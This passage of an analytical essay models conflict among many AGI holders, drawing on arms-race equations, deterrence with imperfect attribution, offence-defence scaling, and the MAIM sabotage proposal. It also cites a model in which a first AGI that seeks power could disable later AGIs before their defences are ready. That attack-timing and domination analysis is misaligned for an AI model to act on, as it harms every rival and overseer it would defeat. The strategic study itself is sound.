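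Richardson said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Smith notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that Richardson did not specify what the terms refer to, which made the model widely applicable but impossible to test without further assumptions. Nobody has measured k for AGI holders. The equations show how the danger depends on the number of holders if k stays the same, but k might well change.

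Real rivals also react with a delay. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) finds that when the delay passes a critical length, a balance can become unstable even when both sides have good intentions. Depending on the parameters, the result is either a "chronic arms race" that becomes part of everyday life or what the paper likens to a powder keg. AGI holders would often react late because laboratories keep their strongest systems private for a time.

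### Does a holder run out of attention?

In the table above, a holder reacts to its ninety-ninth rival as strongly as to its first. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, doubt that countries behave like this. They argue that wars should become rarer and less intense as the number of great powers rises from two to many. As quoted in the reading notes *deutsch and singer multiple power* (2008), they reason that a country must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before the two drift towards armed conflict, and that every additional country leaves less attention for each of the others. If the minimum were 10 per cent, a holder that divided its attention equally among ninety-nine rivals would give each about 1 per cent, which is too little to lead to armed conflict with any of them.

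In Richardson's equations, suppose each holder has a fixed total reaction K, divided equally among its n − 1 rivals, so its reaction to each is K/(n − 1). The race is then stable when K is below a, regardless of the number of holders. With K = 0.5, a = 1 and g = 1, arms settle at 2 whether there are two holders or a hundred. The truth could also lie between a fixed total reaction and a fixed reaction to each rival. If a holder's reaction to each rival shrank only with the square root of the number of rivals, its total reaction to ninety-nine rivals would be about ten times its reaction to one.

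Attention was certainly scarce in the foreign ministries of 1964, but it may be less scarce for a holder who can assign a copy of an AGI to watch each rival day and night. Chips and money would still limit how the holder could respond, but they would end the growth only when the holder had nothing left to spend, as with Gan's four laboratories, which put everything they can into research. Kenneth Waltz, another theorist of international politics, raised an older objection, that divided attention breeds miscalculation and so makes war more likely.

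Deutsch and Singer noted in a footnote that their argument does not account for radical changes in the number or effectiveness of weapons. Repeated self-improvement is such a change. They also concluded that in the long run even a balance among many powers destroys itself, though more slowly than one between two tight blocs. As evidence, they cited Italy, where the number of city states fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They hoped that a world of more powers would allow time to find a better basis for order.

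A holder might also decide to watch only its strongest rival. This makes sense if its rivals are unlikely to join forces, because a holder that can withstand the strongest can then withstand any of them. Among equals, the race is stable when k is below a, as it is for two holders. But one unusually ambitious holder can have a large effect on the rest. If a = 1, k = 0.5 and g = 1, everyone settles at 2. If g then rises to 4 for a single holder, that holder settles at 6, and the other ninety-nine, who are all watching it, go from 2 to 4. They would have reached only 2.03 if they had reacted to the average of their rivals.

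So when everyone watches the leader, one ambitious holder determines how fast they all move, as the most eager player does in Polborn's model. This seems the most realistic of the three cases, because developers and the press closely follow which model is ahead.

### How a small fear spreads

The holders in Richardson's model react mechanically. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that careful reasoning can also produce an arms race, even when each side is almost certain that the other would rather not arm.

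In their model, two players decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A player who stays unarmed while the other builds loses d. Building costs c, an amount that differs from player to player and that only the player itself knows. Building alone also brings an advantage worth µ. Most players have a c between µ and d, so they would build only if they thought the other side might. The few with c below µ build in any case. A player who thinks the other will build with probability p should build if

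c < (1 − p)µ + pd

Let d be 10 and µ be 0.08, and let c lie anywhere between 0 and 8 with equal probability. One player in a hundred then has a cost below 0.08 and always builds. The fear spreads from there:

1. Every player has to allow for a 1 per cent chance that the other is one of these committed builders. This makes building worthwhile for anyone with a cost below about 0.18, which is 2.2 per cent of players.
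2. Everyone can work that out, so the chance that the other side builds is at least 2.2 per cent. Building now pays for anyone with a cost below 0.30, or 3.8 per cent of players.
3. The share rises to 5.7 per cent, 8 per cent, 11 per cent and so on. After fourteen steps it includes everybody.

A player could work through all these steps of the argument quickly. Both players then build, although there is a 98 per cent chance that neither is a committed builder. Each loses 4 on average, and neither gains any advantage.

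The fear reaches everyone if, for every possible cost c,

F(c) × d ≥ c

where F(c) is the probability that the other player's cost is below c. In other words, there must always be enough players slightly keener than oneself. Suppose that 1 per cent still always build but everyone else's cost is between 4 and 8. The first step again makes building worthwhile below 0.18, but nobody new has a cost that low, and the fear dies out. Both sides arming is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one. The committed builders are as common as before. What has gone is the chain of slightly less eager players that connected them to the reluctant majority.

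With more players, the fear can spread past that gap. Baliga and Sjöström's example has only two players, so this is an extension of it. Suppose that a single armed rival does the same damage, d, however many others there are. With ninety-nine rivals, the chance that at least one is a player who always builds is about 63 per cent. Building is then worthwhile for anyone with a cost below 6.3, which includes 59 per cent of players, and at the next step it is worthwhile for all of them. The gap is wide enough to stop the fear from spreading among fifty players, but not among sixty.

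### When talk helps

Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which players announce themselves as doves or hawks and these announcements are informative, even though the most aggressive player also wants the other side to stay unarmed and will say whatever makes that more likely.

| Player | Announces | Then builds |
|---|---|---|
| Very tough (lowest costs) | Dove | Always |
| Fairly tough | Hawk | Unless the other also announces hawk |
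| Normal | Dove | Only if the other announces hawk |

The very tough pose as doves because they want an unarmed opponent. The fairly tough care most about not being caught unprepared, and by announcing themselves as hawks they always learn what the other side will do. Their announcement removes them from the self-declared doves, leaving a gap in costs between the very tough and the normal players that stops the fear, as in the example above.

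With the original numbers, both sides always build if they cannot talk. In the equations, 14 per cent of players are very tough, 6 per cent are fairly tough and 80 per cent are normal. When the two sides can talk, neither builds in about 65 per cent of cases. That figure rises to 95 per cent if only one player in ten thousand always builds. The drawback of talking is that a normal player sometimes trusts a very tough one and loses 10.

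Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of all these types. Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany for 1913 and would have kept to it, but the Germans responded as hawks and the arms race continued. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German navy to 35 per cent of the British fleet, but he did not intend to respect the limit. The nuclear test ban of 1963 may have been an agreement between two sincere doves.

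Talk has no such effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains by arming even if it fully trusts its rival not to. Baliga and Sjöström think a prisoner's dilemma is more likely when striking first brings a large advantage. Talks between AGI holders could therefore prevent a race caused by mutual suspicion, but not one in which a holder gains by starting alone. It is also unclear how well the result applies to a hundred holders. If 14 per cent of them were very tough, a normal holder could be practically certain that several of its ninety-nine rivals were lying.

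### When preparation reassures or deters

Some preparations don't provoke a response. In Jervis's account, one side's missile submarines don't endanger the other's, so each side can build as many as it likes and the other can ignore them. In Richardson's terms, k is close to zero. But Jervis adds that if onlookers take the number of missiles as a sign of resolve, a country may feel that it has to keep up anyway. Onlookers could easily come to treat scores on AI benchmarks the same way.

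According to *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because small forces are then enough to deter an attack. But the paper also finds that their welfare falls and then rises as attack becomes easier, so a moderate advantage for attackers can be worse than a great one. Measures that make attack only somewhat harder would therefore not necessarily leave AGI holders better off.

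Whether a show of strength calms a rival depends on what the rival wants. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes greedy states, which others should deter, from insecure states, which become more dangerous when frightened. Mistaking either kind for the other is harmful. British leaders of the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because they believed that fear had caused the previous war. With a hundred holders of AGI, the problem is harder because each holder's system faces all the others, so improving it to deter one greedy rival also frightens every insecure one.

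*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) explains a rival's response to toughness by the circumstances rather than the rival's character. A tough stance provokes a tough response if conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the other side back down. An obedient AGI that could disable a rival's computers overnight, with few casualties, would meet both conditions for a spiral of escalation.

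Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always in a security dilemma and almost always respond by competing. He thinks theories about offence and defence fail to explain this. If he is right, better defences would do less to calm AGI holders than Jervis's table implies.

A belief about what a rival will do can be enough to start an arms race. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, but they think it might start if American talk of a race takes hold. For that to happen, China's leaders would only have to change their estimate of what the Americans were about to do, not their own aims.

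Not every frightened holder has to respond by speeding up. Katzke and Futerman note that a state which cannot keep pace in an arms race may try to disrupt its rival's programme instead. If there were a hundred holders and most lacked the chips to train a frontier system, disruption would be more practical than racing for nearly all of them.

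## Would attackers have the advantage, and could many holders deter one another?

Frightened holders can safely wait if their defences are good. Herd expects attack to be easier than defence, and so doubts that their defences would be good. An attacker chooses the time and place, while a defender has to protect everything it values, all the time.

But a holder who strikes first to end the competition must leave every rival unable to hit back, not just damaged. Suppose it has ninety-nine rivals and can disable any one of them with 99 per cent reliability. If its attempts succeed or fail independently, it has only a 37 per cent chance of disabling them all. To raise that to 91 per cent, it would need 99.9 per cent reliability against each.

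The offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending, may also differ from field to field. A reader of Herd's post replied that biotechnology came closest to favouring attack as strongly as Herd assumed, and was much less convinced about other fields. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also think attackers have the advantage in biology, and say the same of infrastructure whose operators are slow to fix its software. In biology, an infection spreads by itself, but people have to develop, test and deliver a vaccine. In many other fields, the balance may depend on how much each side invests.

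### When both sides invest more

In 1940 Germany went round the end of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France had built along part of its eastern border but had not extended along the Belgian one, partly because of the cost. A wall along half a border is much less than half as useful as a complete one. If both countries had spent twice as much, the defence might have done better, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*

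They find the same pattern in software. Suppose a defender's software contains N flaws. An attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and repairs D, with each side searching independently. The defender has missed a fraction (N − D)/N of all flaws, so the expected number that the attacker can use is

A × (N − D)/N

If the attacker and the defender each find 10 flaws out of 100, the attacker can use 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can use 25, but if each finds 90, it can again use only 9. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The table extends the calculation to ninety-nine rivals who search independently.

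| Flaws each holder finds, out of 100 | Flaws a single rival can use | Flaws at least one of 99 rivals can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 |

When holders invest little in finding flaws, each is far less secure among a hundred holders than among two, because almost every flaw it misses will be known to at least one rival. Once each holder finds nearly all the flaws, the number of rivals hardly affects its security.

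Holders who use the same software could also share the flaws they find. If each finds 10 of 100 flaws, fifty holders who share will together miss about half a flaw on average. They would gain less if they all ran copies of the same AI model and kept finding the same ten. But Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that such overlap also helps a lone defender, whose search then finds the flaws the attackers know about.

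Their pattern holds only if the defender can close every gap. Missile defence probably doesn't meet this condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and, in large numbers, would get in one another's way. If each interceptor has an even chance of stopping its missile, ten interceptors let through about five of ten missiles, and a hundred let through about fifty of a hundred. More investment by both sides then only helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might be able to fill the space around a target, but are far from certain.

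Even if defence eventually gains the advantage, the transition could be dangerous. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* explains that a moderate advantage for attackers is worse than a great one, because states need large, expensive forces to deter attack and the wars that still happen are large too. Holders who started with weak defences and kept investing could pass through this range of moderate attacker advantage.

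### What AI has done to cybersecurity so far

In 2019, people could still consistently find software flaws that automated tools missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought better tools might help attackers at first, but would decisively favour defenders if the tools ever found most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

Their formula leaves out the time users take to install repairs. In 2026, Epoch AI's researchers got an open-weight model to produce attacks on Firefox using flaws that the defenders had already repaired. A defender can therefore find every flaw and still be exposed until its users install the repairs. The researchers had no such success with Chrome, so the attacker's advantage seems to vary even between browsers.

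A defender with access to the best closed model can spend months looking for flaws before anyone can download an equally good system. But AISI's measurements show that this head start has shrunk since 2025, and defenders don't have it against attackers who also use the best models. AI seems to help defenders where repairs spread within days, and attackers where repairs take months, as they do in much of the infrastructure that worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

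### Does the attack arrive before the defence?

A good defence is useless if it comes too late. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first AGI could disable all later ones before they were ready. Their AGIs seek power for themselves, but the same arithmetic applies to an AGI whose holder orders the attack. It uses three lengths of time:

- AT is the time the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack.
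- DT is the time a follower needs to plan and put in place a defence.
- LT is the follower's lag behind the leader.

Before either can act, it also needs a takeoff time, TT, to get from a new AGI to one that can plan an attack or defence. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack lands after TT + AT, and the defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. The attack therefore comes first if

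TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

AT < LT + DT

Takeoff time cancels out, so a slow takeoff does not protect a follower unless it changes the lag, the attack time or the defence time. Suppose the follower is 60 days behind, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3. Counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, the attack lands on day 6 and the defence is ready on day 63. To be safe, the follower would have to start its defence at least 57 days before its own takeoff ended, using weaker systems or somebody else's help. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, the defence is ready on day 18, 12 days before the attack lands. Allowing for an error of a few days in each estimate, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance that the attack comes first in this second case at about 0.3 per cent.

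A follower could also attack, but it would succeed against a leader who defends only if LT + AT < DT. A lag therefore helps the leader both when it attacks and when it defends.

Faster self-improvement shortens AT and DT, because a more capable system plans attacks and defences more quickly. But it does not change the follower's lag in days if the follower retraces the leader's path. The table starts from the example with the 15-day lag.

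| Change | Attack lands | Defence is ready | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 30 | Day 18 | Defence |
| Both holders attack and defend twice as fast | Day 15 | Day 16.5 | Attack |
| They do so, and the lag also halves | Day 15 | Day 9 | Defence |
| Only the lag changes, doubling to 30 days | Day 30 | Day 33 | Attack |

A lag that was harmless can become decisive just because everything else speeds up. The follower would then be less safe, even though both holders had become better at defence. Physical delays could make this better or worse, because they slow both sides. However clever their systems are, attackers who need factories will be slow, and so will defenders who must replace equipment or persuade millions of people to install a repair.

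To become the only holder left, an attacker must beat every rival's defence, and the rival closest to it in strength will usually be the hardest to beat. Adding holders also tends to narrow the gap between the leader and the runner-up, and it forces an attacker to divide its resources among more targets. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect domination by one AGI to be less likely when there are more AGIs. They add that an AGI unsure whether it is ahead has more reason to defend than to attack. The hundred AGIs in the thought experiment would lack this reason for caution because they know one another's strength.

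In the model, a completed defence stops every attack, and a successful attack disables its target for good. In reality, a holder could survive an attack with part of its strength, and its response would matter to the attacker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that if a failed attack leaves the attacker no worse off, any chance of success is reason enough to try.

### Retaliation that survives

A holder of AGI deters attacks by threatening to retaliate whether or not the attack succeeds. For this to work, the holder must still be able to retaliate after an attack and must be able to identify the attacker, and others must believe the threat.

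An AGI's weights can survive almost any attack if its holder hides copies, but the chips are harder to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that frontier data centres are so large, and give off so much heat, that their owners cannot easily move them underground. After an attack, a victim might therefore still have the weights but no chips to run them on, and would have to retaliate with weapons it kept elsewhere.

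Nuclear states have such weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think these states could probably protect their weapons well enough to deter a rival that was ahead in superintelligence. The arithmetic of missile defence supports this view, because it favours whoever fires the missiles, including a state that is retaliating. But there are only nine nuclear states, so even if all of them were among the hundred holders, the other ninety-one would need another way to retaliate or a protector.

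### One culprit among ninety-nine suspects

The source of a computer attack is often unclear, unlike that of a missile. In 1998 the US Department of Defense traced attacks on its networks to Abu Dhabi, at first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, use this case and others to introduce a model of deterrence with many possible attackers.

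An attacker's expected penalty is roughly the penalty multiplied by the chance that the victim blames the right holder. Suppose an attack is worth 10 to the attacker and the penalty from retaliation would be 100. The threat of retaliation then deters the attack if the chance of correct blame is above 10 per cent. A victim choosing at random among ninety-nine equally likely suspects would be right about 1 per cent of the time, so the expected penalty would be only about 1.

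A sensible victim would not pick at random, because hitting an innocent holder is costly and makes a new enemy. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, the victim retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. If the suspects are equally likely to attack and there are no false alarms, their formula for the probability that the evidence points to the right suspect becomes

L/(L + n − 1)

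Here n is the number of suspects. L, the strength of the evidence, is how many times more likely the evidence would be if this suspect were guilty than if any one of the others were.

| Suspects | Certainty with no evidence | Certainty when L = 20 | L needed for 75% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 95% | 3 |
| 8 | 13% | 74% | 21 |
| 99 | 1% | 17% | 294 |

If one of the nine nuclear states attacks another, the victim has eight suspects. A victim with ninety-nine suspects would be very unsure who attacked, even with evidence that would be almost enough to identify the attacker if there were only two.

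An aggressive holder makes this worse. Suppose one of the ninety-nine is fifty times as likely to attack as any other. Evidence with L = 20 against a quieter holder then gives only 12 per cent certainty that it attacked, instead of 17. The quieter holders attack more often too, because suspicion falls on the aggressive one. According to US officials, Russian military intelligence did something similar at the 2018 Winter Olympics, when it attacked from North Korean internet addresses.

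A victim who always blames the usual suspects invites the same trick. "Imperfect attribution makes deterrence multilateral," as Wolitzky told MIT News.

Better detection does not always help either. In another of Baliga and colleagues' examples, Iran has two possible attackers. Israel attacks in 80 per cent of the cases where it can, and Saudi Arabia in 50 per cent. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but some of those attacks now look Saudi. Iran becomes too unsure who is responsible to retaliate against either country, so both attack whenever they can. AGIs that noticed every intrusion but could not trace it might weaken deterrence in the same way. Better detection does strengthen deterrence if it does not change how well the defender can tell suspects apart.

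### Do more potential retaliators deter better?

Another reader of Herd's post saw the nuclear record as a reason for hope. The reader argued that everyone else would naturally ally against an aggressor, so deterrence should grow stronger as the number of armed states rises.

Having many holders can help deter attacks if everyone knows who the attacker is. If each bystander has an independent 5 per cent chance of punishing an attack, the chance that at least one does so is 30 per cent among nine states, with seven bystanders, and 99 per cent among a hundred holders, with ninety-eight. But each bystander may leave the dangerous work to the others. If each one's chance of acting is inversely proportional to the number of bystanders, the overall chance stays at about 30 per cent. And even a large alliance cannot punish an attacker that nobody can identify.

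More holders also create more opportunities for conflict. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs that could quarrel, and a hundred AGI holders would form 4,950. The nine states have avoided nuclear war with one another, but they can usually see missiles coming, so their record is weak evidence about a hundred holders who can attack without revealing themselves.

### Sabotage before anyone dominates

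Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states would act before they were attacked, disabling any rival's project that seemed about to give that rival control over everyone else. They could start with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Since each state would expect this, none would try to dominate the others.

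Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM is pre-emption, so it doesn't depend on being able to retaliate after an attack or on knowing who the attacker was. A developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it cannot tell who would carry it out. This avoids the problem of the ninety-nine suspects unless a victim of sabotage decides to retaliate and has to guess who was responsible.

Wildeford and Delaney object that there is no clear threshold for sabotage. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a project can approach superintelligence in small steps, perhaps in a hidden data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research by a large number of AI systems would be a usable threshold. They add that vague threats can also work, since the United States has never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid.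 Still, if a laboratory hands its research over to AI gradually, as Google's assessors described in October 2026, a rival has no obvious point at which to act.

David Abecassis fears that automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, getting from AGI to superintelligence takes 164 days, which would leave rivals some time for sabotage, but only if they noticed when it began.

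Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that the threat of sabotage may give a state little reason to stop, because it loses its project whether it gives up or is sabotaged. If a project costs 10 and success is worth 100, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 90 per cent of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify stronger measures. These consequences make racing less attractive, but they may not be enough to deter a state when the whole future is at stake.

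A threat of sabotage must also be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might then prefer risking American domination later to risking nuclear war now. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* claims that MAIM produces no Nash equilibrium at all, which is too strong as a general claim. If sabotage nearly always works, and every state would rather carry it out than be dominated, then holding back is each state's best choice while the others hold back. The dispute is therefore over whether those conditions are met.

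### From a few great powers to a hundred holders

Under MAIM, a single capable rival that finds a project intolerable is enough to endanger it, so the threat is more reliable with a hundred holders. If each rival has an independent 5 per cent chance of stopping a project through sabotage, eight rivals stop it 34 per cent of the time and ninety-nine stop it 99 per cent of the time, which is enough to discourage the racer in the example above.

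The risk of a mistake grows in the same way. Suppose each rival has a 1 per cent chance in a given year of mistaking a particular harmless project for a bid for dominance. The chance that at least one does so is 8 per cent with eight rivals and 63 per cent with ninety-nine, and it is higher if there is more than one such project. Each mistaken attack could start a fight with a holder who had done nothing wrong.

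Hendrycks and colleagues did not design the scheme for a hundred holders, some of them private individuals. They want to keep the most dangerous capabilities in the hands of rational states and away from rogue actors, and with that many holders, that part of their strategy would already have failed.

A smaller version might still work. If only a dozen or so holders have the chips to race, a few great powers could watch those projects and threaten to disable them. This might slow self-improvement at the frontier, but it would do little to deter the other eighty or so holders, who could attack with copied systems and would have no large data centre to threaten.

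MAIM also depends on frontier projects remaining easy to sabotage. If a great power can hack a data centre, many smaller holders may be able to as well, including thieves who want the weights. If AI instead helps defenders find nearly all their flaws, as it eventually does in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, holders would be better protected from one another, but covert sabotage and cyberattacks, the mildest ways to stop a race, would no longer work. States would then have only missiles to threaten one another's projects with, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

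## How far is the situation from zero-sum?

An AGI holder that could win a war may still prefer peace if peace already gives it most of what it wants. Herd thinks the holders' situation is far from zero-sum, yet he expects them to fight. Game theorists can measure how far a situation is from zero-sum, which helps explain how he could be right about both.

### Two games in one

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split any two-player game into a part where the players want the same thing and a part where one gains exactly what the other loses. If the players get a and b, then

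a = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2

b = (a + b)/2 − (a − b)/2

The average of the two payoffs is the common part, and half the difference is the competitive part.

Kalai and Kalai's example has two hot-dog vendors in a beach town, with 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1. If both choose the beach, they split the customers and earn $300 and $100. If the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport, they earn $600 and $80, which is $280 more in total but $20 less for the second vendor. Kalai and Kalai's solution starts with the highest average the two can reach, $340, and adds what each would get if they competed only over half the difference between their earnings, which is $100 for the first vendor and −$100 for the second. The first vendor therefore takes the beach and pays the second $160 to work at the airport. They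 end up with $440 and $240, each $140 better off than if both had gone to the beach.

The same split works for Conitzer's self-improvement game, in which a player gains 1 by starting a self-improvement process and each process does both players an expected harm of r. When the risks add up, each start changes the players' average payoff by ½ − r. Relative to that average, it raises the starter's payoff by ½ and lowers the other player's by ½, whatever r is.

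| Harm r | Competitive gain to the starter | Common effect on both | Total for the starter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The game is exactly zero-sum only at r = 0.5. Below that, the players have a common interest in starting. Above it, they have a common interest in holding back, which grows with r. Between 0.5 and 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because the common loss is smaller than the competitive gain. The race stops only if the common loss exceeds half a point. The game is equally far from zero-sum at r = 0.25, where both players welcome the race, and at r = 0.75, where both regret it. So Herd can be right both that the situation is not zero-sum and to expect a bad equilibrium.

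If one process is as risky as two, the common part changes but the competitive part does not. The first start still lowers the average by r − ½, but the second raises it by half a point because it benefits its owner and does no further harm. Players who have failed to prevent the first start therefore have no reason to prevent the second.

For a hundred players, one can likewise divide each payoff into the group's average and the player's distance from it. With additive risk, a start puts the starter 0.99 above the average and everyone else 0.01 below, and changes the average by 0.01 − r. The starter's gain relative to the average is nearly double what it was with two players. At r = 0.25, each start lowers the average by 0.24, whereas with two players it raised the average by 0.25. The starter's total is 0.75 in both cases. Adding players therefore leaves the temptation to start unchanged,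 but the players now have a common interest in preventing starts, which two players did not have because each start raised their average payoff.

A deal may involve payments between holders. Suppose that r is 0.75 and that starting is worth 3 to A and 1 to B. By Kalai and Kalai's method, A should start alone and pay B 0.5 to hold back. A then gets 1.75 and B gets −0.25, so each is 0.25 better off than if both had started. B would still prefer that nobody start, but A has no reason to agree to that, since it does well even when both start. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a formula for such a value with any number of players. Kalai and Kalai say their solution requires binding agreements, side payments and players who don't mind risk. AGI holders may not meet any of these conditions.

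### How bad is it if a rival wins?

A simpler measure is enmity, e, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model is how much a team minds a rival's success compared with a disaster. With two teams, success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser. The average, 1 − e/2, is the common part, and each team's distance from it, e/2, is the competitive part. At e = 0.5, these are 0.75 and 0.25. At e = 1, both are 0.5, and the teams still share an interest in avoiding disaster because it would end each one's chance of success. With a hundred teams and e = 1, however, a success is worth only 0.01 to the average team, so teams have little reason to protect one another's projects.

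*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example in which losing is as bad as winning is good and doom is nine times as bad as losing, which amounts to an enmity of 0.2. A reader suggested that losing might be much less bad, since a winner who shared many of the loser's values would probably build a future the loser liked. The winner's political enemies could still suffer badly in the short term.

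Lower enmity does not always make a race less likely, because players who can accept either result have less to fear from a race that is safe enough. If the harm from losing is half as large as the gain from winning, enmity in the example falls to 0.15, and both players prefer racing together to pausing together when the chance of doom is below about 2.7 per cent. With the original numbers, they never prefer racing together.

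Sharing the prize reduces enmity only if the holders value what they share. If the firms in Bova and colleagues' model considered the winner's donations 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, giving away half the prize would lower an enmity of 0.5 to 0.31 instead of 0.25.

### A sure share or a fight for everything

Now suppose a hundred equal holders can each keep 1 per cent of the world's future resources in peace, or one of them can fight for all of it. If it loses, it gets nothing. Let p be its chance of winning and d the fraction of the resources that the war destroys. For a holder who values resources in proportion to their quantity, fighting pays if

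p(1 − d) > 1/100

If a hundred holders have equal shares and the winner of a war takes everything, a holder with a 5 per cent chance of winning gains on average by fighting, provided the war destroys nothing. It would still lose everything 95 per cent of the time. With two holders, each already has half, so the chance of winning must exceed 50 per cent. If the war destroyed half of the resources, each of the hundred holders would need a chance above 2 per cent, and neither of two holders could gain by fighting.

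Other holders may be easier to satisfy. Suppose that a fraction x of all resources is worth

u = x/(x + 0.001)

A tenth of 1 per cent is then worth half as much as an unlimited amount. If an unlimited amount is worth 1, a 1 per cent share is worth 0.909 and everything is worth 0.999. For a holder with a 1 per cent share, fighting is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 91 per cent. The war's destruction makes little difference to this threshold, because half of everything is worth almost as much as all of it. With two holders the threshold is 99.9 per cent.

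Logarithmic value, where each doubling is worth the same, lies between these cases. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* uses it to argue that the prospect of enormous growth weakens the motive for greed. Suppose two actors each hold half of the world's resources. If the total grows by 50 per cent, an actor who takes 90 per cent of the new total gains more than twice as much value as one who takes half. If the total grows a thousandfold, taking 90 per cent adds only about 9 per cent to the gain. The article adds that real people probably care even less about gains on top of great wealth than a logarithm implies. Most would much rather double an income of $100,000 than receive $200 million instead of $100 million.

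In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) expect superintelligence to make growth on this scale possible. They also think it could soon free people from ageing. A holder who accepted a peaceful share might then live for thousands of years, so going to war would risk much more than a few decades of life.

The table shows how likely victory would have to be before a holder would fight, if the war destroyed nothing. In the logarithmic case, resources grow a thousandfold and a loser keeps what it has today. The last column shows how reliable an attack on each of ninety-nine rivals would have to be if the attacks succeeded or failed independently.

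| How value rises with resources | 2 holders | 100 holders | Reliability needed against each of 99 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 50% | 1% | 95.5% |
| Logarithmically | 91% | 60% | 99.5% |
| Levelling off, as in the formula for u | 99.9% | 91% | 99.9% |

As the number of holders grows, each one's peaceful share shrinks while the prize for victory stays the same. This makes seeking victory much more tempting for a holder whose value rises in proportion to its share. A holder whose value levels off is almost as happy with 1 per cent as with 50, but it too would be tempted if its share became small enough. With a thousand holders, its threshold for seeking victory would be about 50 per cent.

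The last column shows the opposite effect when a holder has to defeat its rivals one by one. Each attack must be more reliable with ninety-nine rivals than with one, even if the holder would accept a 1 per cent chance of final victory. The low threshold is most dangerous when a single attack would work against all rivals or none, as with a flaw in software that all the holders use.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that agents with different values may do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. This holds even for holders that want as much as they can get, if they are equally strong. If a hundred of them fought, each would have a 1 per cent chance of winning everything, which is worth no more than a guaranteed 1 per cent share, and less if the fight destroys anything. Compromise is at risk when a holder believes that its chance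 of winning is larger than its share, as it might after a breakthrough, and several holders can believe this at once. One such holder may be enough to start a fight, and a large group is more likely to include one.

### Do the rich want less?

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a reason to doubt that abundance will satisfy anyone. Most people have some wants that modest wealth can meet and others that it cannot. As they become millions of times richer, they meet the first kind and spend the rest of their wealth on the second. The wants that are slowest to be satisfied therefore take most of the resources.

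Those remaining wants may not be generous. Forethought imagines people who want twice as many years of bliss, thousands of copies of themselves, galaxies to collect, or more galaxy-sized art than a rival has. The last of these is zero-sum however large the universe is, and *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* likewise concedes that growth does little about the desire for power over others. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the income that their $16 trillion could earn, which is weak evidence that wealth does not make people generous. Generous wants can also be as hard to satisfy as selfish ones, since someone who wants to fill the galaxies with happy people can always use another galaxy. But such a holder would at least see harm to a war's victims as a reason not to fight.

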